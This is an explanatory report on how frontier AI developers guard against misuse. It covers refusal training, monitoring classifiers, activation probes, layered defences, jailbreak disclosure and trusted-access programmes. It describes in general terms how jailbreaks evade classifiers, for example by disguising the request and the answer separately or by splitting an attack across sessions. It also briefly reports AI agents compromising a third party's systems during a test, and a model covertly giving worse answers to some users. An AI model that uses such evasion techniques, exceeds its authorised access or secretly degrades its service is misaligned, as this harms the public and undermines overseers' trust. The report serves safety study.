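# Safeguards against misuse of frontier AI models, and how their weaknesses are found and reported to governments

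## What misuse safeguards are and why they can fail

Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using AI models to cause serious harm, especially through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, run smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, suspend suspicious accounts, and reserve some capabilities for users they have vetted. These measures matter most for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because such models can give attackers help that other tools cannot. None of these measures is perfect, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. Developers do not expect to eliminate them.

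Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, build the safeguards and decide when a model is ready for release. Outside testers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the security company Irregular, examine models by agreement with the developer, often before public release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, looks for weaknesses in frontier models to inform governments and help developers strengthen their systems, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the American government.

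### Misuse and misalignment

An AI model could contribute to a catastrophe if a malicious person used it as a tool, or if the model took harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, treats these as separate problems with separate safeguards. Its examples of misuse are professional hackers automating their attacks and terrorists consulting a model while developing a biological weapon. The second problem is misalignment, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers and users intend. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents were running a cybersecurity test when they compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

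The distinction between misuse and misalignment affects what a developer has to show. Under its framework, OpenAI can address misuse by arguing that users cannot extract the dangerous capability, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or that the people with access will not use it for severe harm. Arguments about misalignment concern the model itself, such as whether it can carry out a long attack alone and whether it reliably follows instructions. Some protections address both risks. A system that blocks attack code can block it whether a user requested the code or the model wrote it unprompted, although OpenAI also runs a separate monitor for misaligned actions.

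The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 with a system card, the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes scenarios the company considered, such as self-spreading attack code against a widely deployed system, the disruption of industrial controls, and a major intrusion into international finance.

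### Dual use

Dangerous requests are hard to block because they don't always look dangerous. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a company's security team might ask a model to search a program for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, and an intruder might make the same request in order to break in. Even a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, helps the security team confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it.

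Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. It also cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A model that refused all work with pathogens and toxins could not have helped with this work.

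People with harmful aims can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. A developer usually sees the request and some of the account's history, but not the person's purpose, so it must either turn away some legitimate users or help some malicious ones. Anthropic chose the first when it released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, blocking almost all biology queries, including harmless ones. It narrowed the block in August, but still sent queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model.

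### Capability thresholds

These restrictions have drawbacks, so developers try to match them to what a model can do. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. In OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one with Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The definitions for the two areas of misuse are as follows.

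| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with suitable equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits of every severity across many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and executes novel attacks on such targets from a broad goal alone. |

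A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level must also have them during development, because someone who steals the model, or the model itself if misaligned, could cause harm before public release. To decide a model's level, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, assuming that a determined attacker may get past the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better ways of drawing them out may appear later.

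OpenAI applies the thresholds in the table using both test scores and what it calls holistic judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI's protections remain stronger than the competitor's and the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

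OpenAI first applied the upper level, Critical, to GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the unfinished model. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI isolated its testing environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development at this point until OpenAI had specified safeguards adequate for the Critical level, but OpenAI held back only some of the work and continued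 the rest under tighter controls.

The Critical rating is no longer unusual. OpenAI gave it to both models it launched in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### Defence in depth

Every safeguard sometimes fails, so developers layer several, an approach known as defence in depth. Suppose a user with no special permissions asks GPT-6 Astra to find a new flaw in widely used server software and write an exploit for it.

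The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse disallowed cyber tasks, including disguised requests for them, and it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. If the model starts to answer anyway, smaller AI systems called classifiers label the request, the answer or the model's internal activity as allowed or harmful. They pass suspicious material to a more careful automated reviewer, which can block the answer before the user receives it.

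At OpenAI, repeated attempts to build exploits can trigger deeper automated review of an account, and sometimes human review. OpenAI may then add monitoring, limit what the account can do, or suspend it. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities blocked for everyone else. Developers also search past activity for patterns of misuse that the immediate checks missed. By then the model has already answered, but the developer can still stop a campaign that depends on many answers.

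The benefit of stacking safeguards depends on whether the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. If the same trick defeats both, so that they miss the same requests, together they still miss one in ten. OpenAI trains its model to refuse harmful biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses.

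Outside testing has shown that one layer of safeguards can make up for weakness in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening when its classifiers were switched off. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test through its training alone.

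Layered safeguards protect against some kinds of misuse better than others. OpenAI worries relatively little about a single biological answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects that someone trying to make a weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and each further request is another chance to detect them. OpenAI acknowledges that this expectation is a hypothesis. In cybersecurity, a user can divide an attack into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products, so a check that covers only one step may not detect the attack.

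### Jailbreaks and the learned boundary

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. A narrow one may work for only one or a few prohibited requests. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests, so the attacker doesn't need a new technique for each. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes an early example for ChatGPT, a passage of text that users could attach to almost any forbidden question to get an answer. Definitions of "universal" vary somewhat. CNAS applies the term to jailbreaks that work across potentially unrelated domains, whereas Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also applies it to a jailbreak that unlocks one entire class of harmful behaviour.

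Jailbreaks are possible because no one writes down the full boundary between allowed and forbidden requests. Instead, a developer collects examples of both kinds and trains a model or classifier until it sorts them well. The system must then sort requests that were not among the examples, and people can phrase a request in practically unlimited ways. CNAS notes that machine learning in general only approximates such a boundary. Better examples improve the approximation, but the system will always sort some requests incorrectly.

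A small number of mistakes might be tolerable with ordinary users, but attackers look for those mistakes. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence of security. A classifier could be right about nearly all everyday traffic and still fail every time someone uses one particular technique.

Developers can reduce the number of harmful requests that get through by blocking more of the doubtful ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the additional, probably harmless requests that it blocks. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests in this margin helps an attacker little. Blocking more requests also causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. No margin can resolve dual-use cases, where a defender and an attacker may send identical words, because even a perfectly trained safeguard would make the wrong decision for one of them.

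OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, and Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible". UK AISI found some form of bypass in every system it tested, according to UK Tech News' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). These views are based on experience rather than mathematical proof, but they have led developers to focus on making jailbreaks slow and expensive to find, and on finding the serious ones before attackers do.

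### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

The search for jailbreaks resembles the older practice of finding and reporting software flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI suggested that paying outsiders to find bypasses could improve AI safeguards much as vulnerability disclosure improves ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The comparison is useful, but the two practices differ in several ways.

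A jailbreak gives an attacker the model's help, whereas an ordinary software flaw typically gives an attacker some power over the systems that run the software, such as the ability to read their data or take control of them. The victims of a jailbreak may be people who have never used the model, and the damage depends on what the model can contribute. A jailbreak that yields only what a search engine or a weaker model would provide embarrasses the developer but adds little danger. The same technique could become serious when a more capable model appears.

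Repairing an AI system also differs from repairing ordinary software. Programmers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, correct them, and confirm that the reported attack no longer works. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that attacks on AI systems exploit patterns learned from data rather than instructions that humans wrote. There is usually no faulty line to correct, so the developer retrains the model or a classifier and measures how often the attack still succeeds. After the June 2026 report of a jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That result does not show how well the classifier would block a technique that nobody has tried. The new classifier also caused more false positives in routine coding work.

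The developer of a hosted model can change the safeguards on its own servers for every user at once, without waiting for customers to install an update as a software company often must. This is not possible with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

The final difference is who needs to hear about the problem. Someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the maintainer first, and later the users who must install the repair. When GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system during testing, OpenAI told the maintainers and withheld the product names. A jailbreak also needs to be reported privately to the developer, but users have no repair to install and may not be in danger. Other developers may need a warning because the technique could work on their models too. AI Frontiers'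 *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues for telling policymakers as well, and the wider public once it is safe. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak and try it on models across the industry. If the jailbreak gave access to serious cyberattack capabilities, the government could help the likely targets strengthen their defences.

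## Refusal training and the classifiers that watch conversations

Developers can reduce misuse by changing how the model behaves or by using separate AI systems to check its conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do both. Stricter settings block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so a developer can reduce both kinds of error at once only by making the model or the classifier more accurate.

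### Refusal training and safe completions

A language model learns from text, and some of what it learns is dangerous. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model which requests to decline. OpenAI's models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many responses, a grading system scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

The model can give a safe completion instead of a full answer or a refusal, helping as much as the developer's policy allows while leaving out the dangerous part. For example, it might explain how doctors treat poisoning by a toxin but not how to produce the toxin.

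For biology, OpenAI trains its models on real conversations, artificial ones, and mixtures of the two that start from scenarios of how someone might develop a weapon. In cybersecurity, the model often works as an agent, running programs and connecting to other computers. OpenAI therefore also trains it in simulated workplaces modelled on real use, where it has to avoid dangerous actions as well as dangerous text. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on a second version of the cyber policy, used for the stricter refusals that risky accounts receive. This version excludes most of the dual-use work that the standard version allows.

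OpenAI tests the results using biology requests that it kept out of training. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Type of request | What the score measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe responses | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use | Safe responses | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Absence of needless refusals | 0.989 | 0.978 |

The share of severe requests that received unsafe responses fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while the share of harmless requests that were needlessly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI calls the rise slight. It also reports that when SecureBio tested the models with safeguards on, the share of harmless biology requests that got through also fell, from 99% with Sol to 95.3% with Astra.

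This trade-off was much worse in some earlier models. GPT-5.4 scored 0.961 on severe requests but only 0.696 on benign ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so it needlessly refused about three harmless requests in ten. Astra does better on both counts. These tests cover the models without classifiers and include prompts from red-teamers, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users encounter either error.

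### Adversarial training

Training on straightforward requests does not prepare a model for people who disguise what they want. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks on the model, trains it to respond safely to them, and then looks for new attacks that still work. OpenAI has automated much of this with GPT-Red, a model that generates attacks. It trained GPT-Red through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker improves by competing against a defender.

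A model trained this way may learn to recognise particular attacks without becoming harder to fool in general. To check for this, OpenAI generated half of its test prompts with an attacking model that had contributed no training data. Astra refused far more of the test prompts than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests some of its resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. A determined outsider could still use methods that none of OpenAI's attacking models has tried.

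Refusal training alone has sometimes provided very little protection. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model without classifiers, and it refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts. Results like this are the main reason developers also use systems outside the model to check conversations.

### OpenAI's real-time monitoring

OpenAI checks conversations while the model is still answering. It introduced the current system with the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 and kept the design for Astra.

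The earliest check examines the model's internal activity. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. OpenAI uses activation classifiers to detect patterns in these numbers that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content. When they find one, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the answer resumes.

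Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each one. It reserves the pausing system for higher-risk uses, but every conversation goes through a two-tier monitor.

The first tier is a fast topic classifier that checks whether content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It does not assess whether the content is dangerous, so a homework question about vaccines and a question about weapons could both count as biology. OpenAI runs several such classifiers, some of which use activations, and if any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier.

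The second tier is a safety reasoner, a language model that OpenAI has trained to apply its policies. It decides which category in OpenAI's list of threats the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. A reasoning model needs more time and computing power than a topic classifier, so OpenAI uses it only for conversations on sensitive subjects.

The monitor also blocks some dual-use help that the model's own training allows. In cybersecurity, this includes large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities by people outside OpenAI's trusted-access programme. In biology, it includes help troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses.

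OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 version of the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, drawn from real traffic, internal investigations and artificial examples. It detected 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI also estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. The company expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate users more often, and let people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

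### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about how it builds its classifiers and what they cost to run. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a written list of content to allow and content to block. In the 2025 paper's example for chemical weapons, the allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the blocked content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals.

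Sharma and colleagues turned this list into training data by having a model without refusal training write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added many ordinary requests so that the classifiers would not flag every mention of chemistry. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

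The 2025 system used an input classifier to examine the user's request and an output classifier to examine the answer as the model produced it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate crossed a threshold.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to obtain answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

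That early version refused too many requests for everyday use. The researchers then built a more practical version, with classifiers for chemical weapons, and tested it with automated evaluations. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. On real traffic it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The human testers attacked the early version, but the small rise in refusals was measured on the later one, so the paper did not show that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of expert attack and remain convenient to use.

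*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that attackers could get around this design. The input classifier saw only the request and the output classifier saw only the answer, so an attacker could disguise each to look harmless on its own. The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one technique and to 32.3% under another. The researchers worried that attackers would find disguises that weakened the model less.

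The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It was more robust but increased the computing power the safeguards needed by half. To reduce this, the researchers had a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass on only what it flagged, about a tenth of it, to a larger one. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users because its flags lead to a closer check rather than a refusal.

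They made a further saving with linear probes, which are very simple activation classifiers. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open-weight model, the researchers calculated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

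One misleading token could trigger such a simple detector, so the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Some harmful answers also begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag these openings because the whole example is labelled "harmful". To avoid this, the researchers gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. This also heavily penalised confident false alarms, which matter because a single flag can end an answer. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

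In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs:

| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design (input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
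| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's clearest advantage is its low refusal rate. The rate was 0.05% over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which is an upper limit on false positives, since some of the flagged requests may have been harmful. The researchers compare this with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design itself may account for a fairly small part of the improvement.

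The evidence for greater robustness is promising but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four, so luck could explain part of the difference. No one found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The bounty programme had not produced such a jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

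### Cyber categories and the safety margin

A classifier can only be as useful as the definition of what it should block. Much security work is dual use, so Anthropic divides cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
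| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known, legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
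| Benign use | Secure programming, debugging, installing security updates, analysing malicious software, education | Allow |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software to see whether the software works. Anthropic blocks requests for help with these activities because it believes attackers would benefit much more than defenders. The high-risk dual use category is closer to the everyday work of security professionals, who imitate attackers to test a client's defences. This work is a crime without the client's permission, which a classifier usually cannot verify from the conversation.

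Anthropic would like Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that many available models could also find, so that someone can fix them, but it wants to block requests to find those that only Fable 5 could find. This boundary will move as competing models improve. It is also difficult to apply, since nobody may know how hard a vulnerability is to find until a model has found it.

The safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic can widen it by making the classifier block requests at a lower level of suspicion. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. It accepted that this would frustrate users so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

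A more accurate classifier can work with a narrower margin. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Users could more easily get help with everyday questions, such as what their symptoms or lab results meant. Anthropic found that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but this finding does not establish how many such requests it now misses.

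When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers), according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By August, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. A legitimate user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, while an attacker gets only the weaker model's help. The fallback protects the public only if the weaker model cannot provide the dangerous help itself.

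Anthropic initially made Fable 5 give worse answers to people who asked for help training frontier AI models, without telling them. After strong criticism, it began openly switching these users to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Even after that change, Understanding AI considered Fable 5's filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model.

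### Google's safeguards for Gemini 4

Google combines similar layers for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30, 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training, safeguards that operate while the model answers, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and trusted access.

Google also staggered its release of Argon, giving it first to vetted cybersecurity experts and withholding it from the general public, citing the risk of misuse, according to 정 (2026) in *구글, '제미나이 4' 공개⋯악용 우려에 일반 접근은 보류*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president at Google DeepMind, said that releasing such advanced abilities safely required a step-by-step approach. In late October, Google again gave cyber defenders first access to a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

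### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a classifier detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The 10 is invented, but the two rates are realistic. OpenAI's biology monitor detected 94.8% of high-risk cases in testing, and Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

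On average, this classifier catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000, so fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags are harmful.

Catching all 10 harmful conversations would hardly change this proportion, because there would still be about 1,000 false alarms. Reducing false positives would help more. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05% of harmless conversations, there would be about 500 false alarms, but genuine cases would still make up only about 2% of flagged conversations.

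A single flag is therefore a reasonable basis for a closer check or a fallback to another model, but a poor one for banning a user. A large service also could not practically review every flag by hand, since a billion conversations would produce about a million false alarms. This is one reason developers first run a classifier that uses little compute, then a more thorough one.

Repeated flags can be much stronger evidence. Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious and every conversation this user has is harmful. Each flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. After one flag the probability is about 1%, and after two it is about 90%.

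This calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among harmless users. A virologist who asks about viruses every day may trigger the same classifier repeatedly, so a count of flags could make a legitimate researcher look like an attacker. Before acting on an account, a developer also needs to consider what the flagged conversations contain and who the user is.

### When layers multiply their protection

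Independence matters for harmful requests too, because it determines how much a second safeguard adds. For safeguards A and B, the chance that a harmful request gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If their errors are independent, the last term is B's ordinary miss rate. Real safeguards often fall between full independence and full overlap. If A and B each miss 5% of harmful requests, and B misses half of the requests that get past A, together they miss 2.5%, or one in 40. With independent errors, they would miss only one in 400.

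OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that separate checks can miss many of the same cases. Its monitor checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer. In OpenAI's biology test, the prompt check detected 87.7% of high-risk cases and the answer check detected 89.7%. If the two checks' errors were independent, both would have missed 1.3% of cases, but the monitor as a whole missed 5.2%.

The overlap appears to be even greater in cybersecurity. The prompt check missed 25.1% of cases and the answer check missed 20.2%, so if their errors were independent, both would have missed 5.1%. The whole monitor missed 19.4%, barely fewer than the answer check alone. These comparisons assume that the percentages describe the same cases, and that a case counted as detected overall if either check caught it. Some overlap is unsurprising because the two checks belong to the same monitoring system.

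OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals and its classifiers separately to reduce such overlap. If both learned from the same examples, both could be weak against a type of request missing from those examples.

Giving safeguards different information also helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared a linear probe, which reads the model's activations, with two separate classifiers that read the conversation. All three learned from similar data. On jailbreak attempts by human red-teamers, the probe's scores matched the better classifier's scores less closely than the two classifiers' scores matched each other. Combining the probe with the better classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

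Safeguards whose errors are largely independent in such tests may still fail together against a new attack, because attackers look for requests that get past every layer. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates can therefore make a system look much safer than it is, so developers also need people to attack the complete system.

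## Limits on who can use dangerous capabilities

Classifiers cannot resolve dual-use cases, because a defender and an attacker may send identical requests. To treat the two differently, a developer needs information beyond the request, such as proof of identity, an employer's backing or the account's past behaviour.

Without that information, safeguards often hinder defenders. By August 2026, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Developers try to reduce this problem by giving vetted users more access, and they restrict or suspend accounts that show signs of misuse.

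### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general-purpose models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and covers more aggressive work such as vulnerability research and exploit development.

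Individuals must be at least 18 and verify their identity. They can apply for Blue but, apart from a few exceptions, not for Red, which OpenAI reserves for approved businesses. OpenAI may ask an organisation about its security capabilities and planned defensive work. OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Signing a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

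Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an administrator must enable them for particular people or projects. OpenAI also requires legal attestations, which put users on notice, but it will often have no independent way to confirm that a system's owner has agreed to a test.

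OpenAI measured how often its models completed security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue. A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a vulnerability is real. In authorised red-teaming, testers attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard access | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
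| Authorised red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. They still refused most of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, which included bypassing logins and chaining several exploits. Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of these. OpenAI sees this as a sign that Blue helps defenders without removing the limits on other activity.

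Those limits largely disappear in the Red tier. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the same kind of request with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Safety in the Red tier therefore depends much more on how well OpenAI chooses customers and how well they secure their accounts, neither of which the completion rates measure.

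The results for Astra also don't apply to every Blue user. As of late November 2026, OpenAI applied standard safeguards to Astra unless the Blue user belonged to an organisation with Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, required a further approval. An individual defender with only Blue could get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model, but not from the Astra models.

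From the start, OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of "alpha testers". The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). This secrecy may protect the testers from being targeted, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well OpenAI selected them.

OpenAI has a separate biology programme for vetted life sciences organisations. The company checks the institution and the intended use before allowing some higher-risk dual-use help. Neither programme turns off monitoring or permits the most dangerous categories of assistance.

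### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic offers two versions of the same underlying model. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The group came from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started in April to let such organisations use its most capable models to secure important software.

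Anthropic lifts safeguards separately for each field. Glasswing partners received a model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. This limits the damage if Anthropic trusts the wrong person, since someone who gains access as a virologist does not also get help with hacking.

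The two versions perform almost identically for most purposes. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a similar pattern for the current generation. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. In cybersecurity, the gap is intentionally large. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive tasks with its classifiers set to block, the model made no progress, although nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers.

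Fable's safety therefore relies heavily on its classifiers. If a jailbreak defeated them, only the model's own refusals would keep the attacker from using the abilities of Mythos. OpenAI relied more on refusal training for GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Blue removed the external checks on cybersecurity requests, but Sol still refused nearly all the advanced ones, so OpenAI had to train a separate model to answer them.

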